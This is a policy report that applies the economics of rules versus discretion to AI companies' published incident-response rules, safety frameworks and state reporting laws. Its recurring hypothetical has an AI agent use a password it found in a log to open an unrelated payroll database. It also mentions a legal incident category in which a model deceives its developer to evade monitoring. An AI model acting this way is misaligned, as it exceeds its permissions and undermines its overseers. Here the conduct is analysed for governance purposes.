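# Precommitted public response rules for AI incidents: when they earn more trust than discretion

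## Published response rules and what AI companies promise now

A precommitted public response rule is an organisation's public statement, made before an incident, of what it will do if one occurs. Bank supervisors and stock exchanges have long used such rules, but they are recent in artificial intelligence. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy of this general kind in September 2023, and other developers followed. California and New York have since passed laws on what a developer must report after a serious incident. The alternative to a precommitted rule is to decide how to respond after an incident happens. Economists have debated the same choice in monetary policy since the 1970s, and much of the debate is about whether people trust an announced plan and what they do if they don't.

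In this report, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside the limits that people have set for it. A *response rule* is a published statement that if a named event happens, a named party will take a named action by a set time. The *trigger* is the event or measurement that sets off the action. Under *discretion*, the developer or regulator decides what to do after the event, without having made a binding statement beforehand. *Trust* means relying on the developer's response to an incident, and acting on that reliance, without being able to control the response. A hospital that builds its booking system on a company's model trusts the company in this sense, regardless of what the hospital's managers think of the company's chief executive.

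### One incident, handled twice

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' software. One Friday night, the agent finds a password in a log file and uses it to open a payroll database unrelated to its task. Nobody loses money, and an engineer notices an hour later.

In one version of the story, the company had published a rule in the spring: if an agent enters a system outside its permissions, the head of security will switch off unattended operation for all customers within four hours, except emergency services on an agreed list, and publish an account of the incident within a week. On Friday night, the head of security looks up the rule and follows it.

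In the other version, four executives join a call. They know more than anyone knew in the spring: the password problem was a fluke, the repair will take a day, and a large customer is running its month-end accounts that night. They may leave the agent running, which may be the right decision, or they may switch it off, as the rule would have required. Either way, a customer who reads about it on Monday cannot tell whether the executives based their decision on the danger or on the large customer's contract, and learns little about what they will do next time.

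The exemption for emergency services follows a worked example in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early incident-response plan for "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. In the example, users put a released model to dangerous new uses. The security team follows an existing playbook and limits how many prompts each customer may send per hour. Safety-critical customers whom the company cleared beforehand keep their access, and the company informs its other customers, the relevant agencies and its industry partners. Such a playbook becomes a response rule when the company publishes it with a deadline and a name attached.

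### Capabilities, events and harms

A rule can be triggered at three stages of a model's development and use. A *capability trigger* is a score above a set threshold on a test of what the model can do, which the developer runs before release. It sets off the action even though nothing has gone wrong yet. An *event trigger* is something that happens while the model is in training or in use, such as a thief copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a user finding a "jailbreak" (a pattern of dialogue that gets the model to break its rules), or an agent opening a payroll database. A *harm trigger* is a death, an injury or a financial loss.

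Choosing among these triggers means trading time against certainty. A death is hard to dispute, though lawyers may well dispute the model's part in it, and a rule triggered by one can only limit further damage. A capability trigger can apply before anyone is hurt, but it depends on a test that only approximates the danger. Evaluators can't ask novices to build a real biological weapon with a model's help, so they set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A poor result on those tasks is somewhat reassuring, but a good result doesn't settle whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Event triggers fall in between, since they depend on something that has already happened, but often only the developer's own staff can see it.

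### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of the response rules AI companies have published concern capability triggers. A developer's published policy on catastrophic risk is commonly called a *safety framework*. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

These documents are based on the if-then commitment, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. In his main example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Once a model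 can do that, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggested a buffer, so that the protections are required when a model comes near the tripwire.

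He also gave a political reason for the form. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never can sign the same commitment, since the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond the testing. That is an advantage, but it also means that some signatories agree to measures they never expect to take.

The companies' own versions varied in firmness from the start. In 2024, OpenAI's framework allowed the company to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after protections, and to develop further only those it rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and possible protections without matching protections to levels. Even OpenAI's firmer version covers only part of what a response rule needs, because it sets conditions for releasing a model but doesn't specify who must do what, and by when, after an incident.

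### What developers promise once something has gone wrong

The best evidence on that point is an assessment from SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept a pledge from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

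One of the 65 criteria deals with incidents. To score highly, a company has to describe in detail what it will do, including how it will reduce the harm and share information. Another criterion covers who decides whether to develop or release a model, and on what basis.

| Company | Decisions on development and release | Procedures for incidents |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 50% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
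| G42 | 75% | 50% |
| xAI | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 25% |
| Amazon | 75% | 25% |
| Magic | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% |

The median is 62.5% in the first column and 25% in the second. Microsoft clearly explained how it decides whether to release a model, but scored zero on how it would respond if the model then misbehaved. NVIDIA scored highest on incidents, largely because it promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans.

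A company can score 50% without having published half a plan. Anthropic's passage begins "We will develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". It names three scenarios: pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to a security incident that involves the weights, and responding to severe jailbreaks, if necessary by restricting access. It also promises exercises. But it does not describe the procedures themselves. For a theft of weights, for example, it does not specify what the response would be, who would order it or whom the company would tell. Measured against the definition of a response rule, the passage has triggers and a party, hints at an action in two of the three scenarios, and has no deadline.

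xAI described its responses in more detail and then attached discretion to every step. In the February 2025 version of its framework it committed to notify law enforcement "immediately"; by August the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind moved the same way. Version 2.0 of its framework listed misuse incidents among the things its monitoring after release should draw on, and version 3.0 replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring".

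These scores have limits. They take published documents at face value, so a company with excellent private procedures and a thin public text scores badly. That would be a serious flaw in a study of internal safety, but it matters less for the question of public rules because outsiders cannot rely on a procedure they have never seen. The incident criterion also makes up only about 1.6% of the total score, and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Finally, Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that drops its promise to pause unilaterally.

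### What the law requires after an incident

Legislators have set more specific deadlines than the companies have, and those deadlines are for reporting incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines appear in the Act's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, and in an analysis by the California State Assembly.

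New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The text on the New York State Senate site gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Like California's law, the act requires a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

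In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. The July 2025 version of the code's safety chapter bases the deadline for a first report on the type of incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

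The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Counsel Stack's copy of the SB 53 definitions lists four kinds, and three require harm: tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth does not require harm, but it is narrow. A model must have deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Friday-night payroll case would not qualify. A theft of weights that has injured nobody so far would not qualify either, though it would start a five-day deadline under the European code.

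The reporting section of California's law also neither requires developers to suspend a model nor gives anyone the power to order a suspension. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may pass it on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The California State Assembly described a passage on shutting down models in an earlier draft of the bill as "a disclosure requirement only", meaning the developer did not have to keep the technical ability to shut anything down.

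MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, summarises SB 53 as requiring large developers to "identify and respond to" critical safety incidents. The law leaves the content of risk management largely to the developer, which must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. The duty to act is therefore roughly as strong as the company's own wording. The state's lawyers could enforce a promise to suspend a service within four hours far more easily than a statement that the company "may" do so. New York's penalties are somewhat heavier, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. On their own, fines for breaking commitments give companies a reason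 to commit to less.

### Whose trust is at stake

A customer who builds on a model takes on some of its operational and legal risk. If she trusts the four-hour rule, she can write a fallback procedure for a sudden shutdown and give the agent important work, such as payroll. Otherwise, she pays for a second supplier or keeps the agent away from that work. A developer that shuts its model down too readily also hurts her.

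Members of the public get less information. In California, individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from January 2027. New York's yearly reports start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). People who trust a developer keep using its products and can leave the subject to specialists, while those who don't may stop using them, press for bans, or report incidents through the Cal OES portal, which is confidential and open to anyone.

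Rival developers have to consider whether restraint will lose them the market. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to consider lowering its own safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, and OpenAI had a similar clause. A company will be more willing to pause after its own incident if it expects rivals to pause after theirs than if it expects them to carry on and gain an advantage.

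Legislators decide how much discretion to give AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a law under which legislators trust developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks. If that trust fails, the obvious alternative is for legislators to write the required action into the statute.

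Employees will often be the first to see an event that triggers a rule. An engineer who expects the company to follow its rule has good reason to report an open database internally and at once, while one who expects managers to explain the incident away may keep quiet or go to the state. SB 53 offers whistleblower protections for going to the state, which the Institute for Law & AI has analysed. In their 2025 frameworks, Anthropic and G42 promised staff anonymous ways to report breaches. Both scored 90% for encouraging people to speak up, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon scored zero.

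## Time inconsistency: why a promise made in advance is tempting to break

Customers, rivals, legislators and employees have to guess whether a developer will follow its response rule when doing so is against its interests. Economic research from the 1970s explains why they should often expect the developer to break the rule, even if the people in charge mean well. A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best plan to announce today but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

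### Houses on a flood plain

Optimal control theory is a technique for steering a system by choosing the best action at each moment, given the system's current state. It suits a rocket, whose position depends only on physics and on what its controllers have done so far. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that it fails for economic policy, because people decide what to do now partly by guessing what the government will do later.

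One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose everyone would be better off if nobody built houses there. Once houses are there, however, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the cost. If people knew that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere, and there would be no houses to protect. But they can see that if enough of them build, the government will protect them. So, unless a law forbids it, they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

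*Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) makes the same argument with disaster relief instead of levees. Officials warn that they will not compensate flood victims, but when a flood comes and television shows the submerged homes, the public demands help and the officials pay full compensation. The next families to build expect the same treatment and ignore the warning. A binding rule could be less harsh than the warning, for example by capping relief at 10 percent of a property's value before the flood.

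The other example is patents. Once someone has invented a drug, society gains most by letting every manufacturer copy it, so the best policy from that day on is to refuse the patent. Few people would propose this, because inventors would stop inventing. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the high prices buyers pay until it expires. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to treat inflation the same way, by comparing the results of whole rules.

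Their use of "consistent" can mislead. They call a policy consistent if each decision in it is the best one when it is made, so the government that builds the levees is consistent and the better plan is inconsistent. Buol and Vaughan use the labels the opposite way.

### A planner who wants what the public wants

According to Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the 1977 result was surprising because it showed that a government can be tempted to break its promises even if all households are identical and it wants only to make them as well off as possible. For the temptation to arise, people must act today on what they expect the government to do later, and their actions must affect others as well as themselves. A family that builds on the flood plain enjoys the whole benefit of its house but pays only a small share of the cost of the levee. Stokey points out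 that the families have the same interests but are not a team. Every family might vote for a ban on building, and each would still build if the ban failed.

The government's aims never change. The announcement of Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, reproduced in UC Davis' *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, traces the inconsistency to differences in "the constraints on the economic policy problem at different points in time". Before anyone builds, the government's decision about levees affects how many houses there will be. Once the houses are built, the decision can only affect whether they flood.

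Kydland and Prescott show this with two periods and a little calculus. A policymaker who chooses the later policy in advance sets the following sum to zero:

*effect of the later policy on welfare when it arrives + (its effect on people's earlier choices × the effect of those choices on welfare)*

A policymaker who waits until the later period sets only the first part to zero, because people have already made their earlier choices. The two policymakers choose the same policy only if the later policy doesn't affect what people do beforehand, or if those earlier actions don't affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott's result holds even for a government that knows how strongly and how soon its measures will work. The economist Milton Friedman had argued for rules in 1948 because governments don't know either.

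### Lying, weakness of will and new information

Time inconsistency differs from lying because a government can face it even if everyone in it is honest. A government that announces "no levees" may sincerely intend to keep its promise. Families who are sure of this should still build, because they are predicting what the government will want to do after the houses are up. The government may later become dishonest, since, as Stokey notes, it gains by misleading people about its future policy.

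Time inconsistency also differs from weakness of will. A weak-willed person acts against his own judgement, usually because he gives too much weight to the present. Kydland and Prescott say that their result is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker takes the whole future into account and acts on her judgement. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* illustrates commitment with Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The story illustrates commitment well but time inconsistency less well, because the Sirens' song would have changed what Odysseus wanted, while Kydland and Prescott's policymaker wants the same thing throughout. The primer's definition fits better: a policy lacks time consistency if a future policymaker has both the means and the motive to break it.

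New information is the hardest of the three to separate from time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott note that uncertainty is not the central issue, because a plan can specify a different action for each observable event. In the Friday-night payroll incident, the new information was that the password problem was a fluke. If the rule's writers would have made an exception for flukes had they thought of it, leaving the agent running is a change of mind based on new information. If they would have kept the four-hour limit even for flukes, because customers plan around it, the executives are reopening a decision that already took such cases into account. The executives may not know which they are doing. Some events are unforeseen, and they are the main argument for escape clauses.

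### The arithmetic of surprise inflation

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, used one equation to explain why a central bank that dislikes inflation might still produce too much of it. Their answer starts from the benefits of unexpected inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, so if prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

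Let π be the inflation rate the central bank chooses and πᵉ the rate people expected. The cost to society is

*cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)*

The first term is the damage from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of surprise, which exists only to the extent that π exceeds πᵉ. a and b measure how much each matters.

Under discretion, the central bank sets inflation after people have formed their expectations. It treats πᵉ as fixed and raises inflation until the harm from a further increase would equal the benefit, which happens at π = b/a. People can do the same calculation, so they expect b/a from the start. Inflation then surprises no one and brings no benefit, leaving society with a loss of b²/2a. If the bank could bind itself in advance, actual and expected inflation would always be equal and the second term would vanish. The best choice would then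 be zero inflation, with zero loss.

However, if people believe in zero inflation, the bank can gain by choosing b/a, which lowers the cost to −b²/2a. Barro and Gordon call the difference in cost between keeping and breaking the rule the *temptation*. They stress that it comes from existing distortions in the economy, not from odd tastes of the policymaker. Taxes and unemployment benefits hold employment below the level society would prefer, so surprise inflation that raises employment helps people. The best outcome is a rule that people trust and the bank breaks. But people who understand the bank's position won't trust the rule, so trying to get that outcome leaves everyone worse off than if the bank had kept it.

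### The same arithmetic for a faulty AI model

What follows is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the sums easy. A company has promised to switch off an AI model as soon as a certain trigger occurs. Let x be the number of days the faulty model keeps running after the trigger, and xᵉ the number of days others expected. The company's loss is

*loss = (a/2)x² − b(x − xᵉ)*

The first term is the part of the harm that the company pays for through claims, repairs and lost goodwill. It grows faster than the number of days, as it would if an agent with a stolen password kept reaching more systems. In the second term, the company earns b in revenue for each day of running and has already lost b for each day of leniency that customers expected, because they bought less or moved important work elsewhere. This example uses a = 1 and b = 2, with amounts in millions of dollars.

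Suppose first that customers believe the promise and the company keeps it. Both x and xᵉ are zero, and so is the loss.

Suppose customers believe the promise, and the company reconsiders on the night of the incident. The contracts are signed, so nothing it does now can change xᵉ. Running for one day would do 0.5 of harm and earn 2. A second day would add 1.5 of harm and earn another 2. A third would add 2.5 of harm and earn only 2, so the company stops after two days. It has then earned 4 and done 2 of harm, so its loss is −2, and this net gain of 2 is the temptation to break the promise.

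Customers can work this out before they sign, so they expect the company to run the model for two days. If they expected zero days or one, the company would still gain by running it for the full two. The company then does run it for two days, which earns 4 and does 2 of harm. It has already lost 4 in business that never came, so it ends with a net loss of 2.

A company might also keep a promise that nobody believed. It would lose the same 4 in business and earn nothing from continuing to run, for a total loss of 4.

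| | Days run (x) | Days expected (xᵉ) | Harm | Revenue | Business lost beforehand | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise believed and broken | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Promise believed and kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion, correctly expected | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Promise kept but not believed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom row shows how distrust can be self-fulfilling. When customers expect leniency, the company loses 4 by being strict and 2 by being lenient, so it is lenient, as they expected. The lecture slides from UC Davis describe the equivalent problem in monetary policy. If workers have demanded high wages because they expect inflation, and the central bank then keeps money tight, unemployment rises above its normal level.

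A promise is hardest to keep in incidents where the temptation, b²/2a, is largest. If daily revenue doubles, the temptation quadruples, from 2 to 8. If instead the harm grows twenty times as fast, a company with no binding promise switches the model off in less than two and a half hours and loses only 0.1 by being free to choose. On these assumptions, a response rule adds little in a disaster where any company would stop at once. It adds most where a profitable system does moderate harm that builds up slowly, as an agent with access to one payroll database might.

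### Do people form expectations about rare events?

People who set wages can learn from decades of monthly inflation figures, but serious AI incidents are rare, and the next one may look nothing like the last. If customers never think about how a developer will respond to one, they won't withdraw in advance, and the developer loses no business by keeping its discretion.

The company's gain from being able to bind itself depends on how strongly customers react to the leniency they expect. In the illustration, let c be the business the company loses for each day of expected leniency, and let b still be the revenue from each day of running. The gain is then c²/(2a). With c = 2, as before, the gain is 2. If customers react half as strongly, it falls to 0.5, and if they don't react at all, it is zero. The best promise also changes, to a shutdown after (b − c)/a days. With c = 1, the company does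 best to promise a shutdown after one day rather than immediately.

Kydland and Prescott's argument requires "just partial predictability of policy", so people need only a general idea of what governments do, such as cutting taxes in recessions. They admitted that economists still disagreed about whether people's forecasts are rational. Financial crises are perhaps the closest parallel to AI incidents, since they are rare and each is different. The Money and Banking primer argues that very large banks take more risk because they expect the government to rescue them in a crisis, whatever the law says about bailouts. This argument is about incentives and the primer does not measure the effect, but it describes people acting on a guess about a rare event.

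There is better evidence that expectations about inflation depend on how a central bank has behaved. The primer reports that when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, US inflation forecasts jumped too. After 1990, by which time the Federal Reserve was acting as if it had an inflation target, large swings in oil prices hardly moved the forecasts. But the Fed needed years of low inflation to achieve this, and AI companies have had published rules only since 2023. Response rules for AI are still at the stage where one policy is replacing another. In the 1996 commentary *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, the economist Bennett McCallum warned that economists have a well-developed theory of expectations under an established policy but "virtually no theory at all" of expectations during such a transition.

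The premise probably holds better for some groups than for others. A bank or hospital that signs a large contract has lawyers who ask what happens in an outage, and a legislator drafting a reporting law has good reason to study how companies behaved last time. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has much less reason to think about how the company handles incidents.

### Is it simply a conflict of interest?

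Unlike a benevolent planner, an AI developer wants revenue, and part of the harm from a faulty model falls on people who have no contract with the developer. Stokey notes in a footnote that a government whose aims differ from the public's has the same incentive to mislead, but that this should surprise nobody. One could say the same of AI companies without the economic argument.

A conflict of interest explains only half of the problem. The losses in the table are the company's own, and it does better by keeping a promise that people believe than by using discretion that people expect. It therefore has a selfish reason to bind itself in advance, which a conflict of interest alone would not give it.

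The other half is a conflict of interest, which a self-imposed rule does not remove. Suppose c = 1 again, and the full harm to the public is four times the part the company bears. The company would want to commit itself to a shutdown after one day. Someone who counted all the harm, but otherwise used the same figures, would want a shutdown after a quarter of a day, or six hours. A company that keeps its own rule can therefore still run a dangerous model for too long. Closing that gap requires a law, or liability for the harm to outsiders.

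Regulators are closer to Kydland and Prescott's planner. Suppose an agency threatens to suspend any model that fails a safety requirement, and hospitals come to depend on one such model for booking and triage. That dependence is like the houses on the flood plain. Once it exists, a suspension may do more harm than the fault, and hospitals that foresee this have less reason to pay for a backup. Buol and Vaughan describe a similar problem in bank supervision, where bankers will be less careful to keep their banks strong if supervisors can keep a weak bank open to avoid the cost of closing it.

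Rules can also limit the damage done by bad policymakers. Stokey suspects that many of the worst policy mistakes came from incompetence or special-interest pressure rather than time inconsistency. In one of her models, a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one alternate at random. The far-sighted government has to distort its own policy to make up for the damage the short-sighted one does to people's expectations. If short-sighted governments are common enough, a simple rule helps because it restrains them a great deal while doing little harm to far-sighted ones. Companies change chief executives too, so a customer who signs a three-year contract does not know who will be in charge if an incident occurs during that time.

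### The temptation to overreact

After a well-publicised incident, a company may be more tempted to do too much than too little. Switching a model off for two weeks makes executives look responsible, while other people have to do the extra work, such as running a hospital's bookings by hand. The officials in Buol and Vaughan's story also overreact when they respond to the television pictures with full compensation.

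The same equation covers this case if x is the number of days of shutdown beyond what safety requires, and b is the credit a company gets for being tougher than people expected. With the same numbers, a company under discretion shuts its model down for two needless days. It gets no credit, because everyone expected the extra days, and customers who anticipated them have already paid for a second supplier. To prevent this, a rule would have to specify both when a model must be shut down and what must be true before it comes back on.

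Concern for revenue will probably outweigh concern for appearances when only the company's engineers know about an incident, and the reverse will probably hold when the incident leads the evening news. The same company may well be too lenient in March and too strict in June, and its customers then have to prepare for both.

### Can a policymaker simply refrain?

So far the argument has assumed that a policymaker who can profit from surprising the public will do so. McCallum disputed this in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that a central bank does not have to behave in a discretionary way just because it has no means of binding itself. He explained his reasoning more fully in the 1996 commentary. Central bankers would like lower unemployment. The Federal Reserve, for example, would have preferred a rate of 4.0 to 4.5 percent to one of 5.5 to 6.0 percent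 if it could have had the lower rate without inflation. But thoughtful bankers can see that they won't fool the public on average, so they stop trying. They still respond to slumps and shocks, but they do not exploit expectations that people have already formed.

Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, reached a similar conclusion in 1998 in a different way. In his experience, nobody at the Fed was pushing for unemployment below its sustainable level, so there was no temptation to resist. He also did not remember being bound by anything. In *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn't*, Blinder (2019) recalled that if the Fed had a policy rule while he was there, "no one ever bothered to tell me about it".

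By McCallum's argument, the executives on the Friday-night call would want the month-end revenue but switch the agent off because they realise that customers will find out. Blinder's argument is that they wouldn't want the revenue in the first place. This is harder to apply to a company, because the large customer has an account manager with a sales target, and someone on the call will represent their interests.

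McCallum's version is more plausible, but in a single incident it requires the executives to give up a gain of 2 that they could take. Kydland and Prescott had argued that nothing makes a later policymaker consider how her decision affects choices people have already made. She may still give up the gain because she cares about her reputation in later incidents, or because restraint is in her character. But before the first incident, customers can't tell her from someone who will take it. McCallum shows that restraint is possible without a binding rule, but customers can't rely on it unless they can predict it.

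Another reply is that commitment can help even a policymaker who has no wish to surprise anyone. Dennis and Söderström (2002), in *How Important Is Precommitment for Monetary Policy?*, studied a central bank with no desire to push unemployment below its normal level, so neither McCallum's objection nor Blinder's applies. After a shock, such a bank does best to promise a gradual response that continues after the shock has passed, because the promise steadies expectations immediately. Once the shock is over and expectations are steady, the bank has no reason to continue, and it will stop early if it decides afresh each period. Using three models fitted to American data, they estimated that the ability to commit is worth as much as removing a permanent error in inflation of between 0.05 and 3.6 percentage points. The benefit ranges from trivial to very large, depending mostly on the model and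 the priorities assumed for the bank.

The same problem can arise after an AI incident. Suppose a developer promises to let outside experts review its agents every month for a year. The promise brings worried customers back in the first month. By the fourth month they have all returned, and a well-meaning manager may conclude that the reviews, which still cost money, have served their purpose. Customers who expect her to think this will be slower to come back in the first place.

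The historical evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Dennis and Söderström describe a 1999 test by the economist Peter Ireland as mixed, because the long-run trends in American inflation and unemployment fit the theory but the shorter swings contradict it. Paul Volcker's record at the Federal Reserve can also support either side. In 1979 he announced that the Fed would slow the growth of the money supply whatever happened to interest rates. In a memoir that Blinder quotes, he wrote that this had left the Fed "lashed to the mast". So even a chairman who badly wanted low inflation saw some use in a binding commitment. But he had imposed it himself, and when it became too restrictive in the summer of 1982, he dropped it without losing his reputation for fighting inflation.

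McCallum's second objection was to solving the problem with a contract between the government and the central bank. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* points out that if the government is tempted too, it may not enforce the contract, and the arrangement will "merely relocate" the problem. Many countries relied on an independent central bank instead, and Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) write that this independence now appears to be under threat. A developer's board faces the same problem if it forbids executives to make exceptions for large customers, because the board also wants the revenue and can still allow exceptions itself.

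## Credibility: what makes others believe the rule will be followed

A board that wants the revenue may excuse executives who break the company's rule, so outsiders need a reason besides the board's oversight to rely on the rule. *Credibility* is how strongly outsiders expect the company to follow its announced rule. A *commitment* is an arrangement that makes breaking the rule impossible or makes the company lose something if it does. For Barro and Gordon, a rule is credible if the policymaker would lose at least as much by breaking it as they would gain. In the example of the faulty AI model, a company that had promised an immediate shutdown could gain $2 million by running the model for two more days. Customers should believe that promise only if breaking it would cost the company at least $2 million.

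### Reputation over repeated incidents

The simplest commitment is the company's concern for what customers will believe next time. Barro and Gordon extended their model to a central bank that sets inflation repeatedly. As long as inflation matches people's expectations, they keep trusting the bank's announcements. If the bank surprises them, they expect the inflation rate it would set under discretion for one period, then trust it again.

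Suppose customers treat an AI developer in the same way. After a broken promise, they expect it to run the faulty model for the full two days at the next incident, so they buy less or move important work elsewhere. The company cares less about that future loss than about money tonight. Let d be the value it puts today on a dollar at the next incident, so that d = 0.9 means 90 cents. Let k = b/a, the two days for which it would run the model if it had made no promise. If the rule allows x days of running, then

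*temptation = (a/2)(k − x)²*

*cost of lost trust = d × (a/2)(k² − x²)*

The strictest credible rule is the one at which the two are equal:

*x = k(1 − d)/(1 + d)*

With d = 0.9, breaking a promise of immediate shutdown gains the company $2 million and costs it $1.8 million in lost trust, so nobody should believe the promise. If the rule instead lets the system run for a few hours first, the company gains less by breaking it, while the cost in lost trust hardly changes. The gain and the cost are equal when the rule allows 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. The four-hour rule in the Friday-night example would be credible because it allows more time than that.

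If incidents come eight periods apart, the company discounts eight times between them, and d falls to 0.43. The strictest credible rule is then 0.8 days, or 19 hours, so customers should no longer believe the four-hour rule.

| | d | Strictest credible rule | Company's loss per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident every period | 0.9 | 0.1 days | $5,500 |
| An incident every eight periods | 0.43 | 0.8 days | $320,000 |
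| No concern for reputation | 0 | 2 days | $2 million |

Reputation is weak when incidents are rare, but even a weak reputation saves the company most of the $2 million, because harm grows faster than running time. The formula may also understate the effect of reputation on AI companies, because customers don't have to wait for the next incident to react. A company that breaks its word in March can lose contracts in April, but only if customers hear about the breach.

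Customers could also stay away for longer. If they never trusted the company again, the strictest credible rule in the rare-incident case would fall from 19 hours to about seven. Barro and Gordon call this "capital punishment" and note that it looks ideal in their basic model, where nobody ever breaks a credible rule. It looks worse when customers can mistake an accident for greed, because they would then permanently abandon an honest company whose shutdown ran late after a switch failed.

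Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to work out how long people would actually withhold their trust. Yuan, Miller and Chen (2006), in *The Making of Optimal and Consistent Policy*, decline to rely on reputation partly for this reason, since the outcome of a repeated game may depend on psychology and culture. Central banks can at least guess from a long history, but nobody knows whether customers would distrust an AI company for a month or for ten years after a late shutdown.

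A good record in small incidents is also weak evidence of how a company will act in a large one. The temptation to break the rule depends on revenue during the incident, while the cost of lost trust depends on ordinary future revenue. Suppose month-end accounts double the company's daily revenue on the Friday night. Breaking the four-hour rule is then worth about $7.3 million, but the lost trust still costs only $1.8 million. Barro and Gordon expected the same of governments at war, which need money badly and care less than usual about later years. An AI company running out of cash is in a similar position.

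### A lenient company that imitates a strict one

The discussion so far has assumed that customers know what kind of company they are dealing with. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984) drops that assumption, and *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) models two types of policymaker. One type can bind itself and always delivers zero inflation. The other can't, but it may imitate the first for a while, because inflation benefits it more when people don't expect it.

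The following path applies Barro's formulas to a sequence of four AI incidents, with d = 0.9. It assumes that the company has kept its promise each time so far, and that customers initially gave it a 10% chance of being truly committed.

| Incident | Customers' belief that the company is committed | Chance that an uncommitted company now breaks its promise | Overall chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
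| 1 | 10% | 49% | 44% |
| 2 | 17% | 54% | 44% |
| 3 | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| 4 | 56% | 100% | 44% |

The last column shows that customers are as wary before the fourth incident as they were before the first, because two effects cancel out. Each kept promise makes customers more confident that the company is committed, but it also brings an uncommitted company closer to the point where it will exploit its reputation by breaking one.

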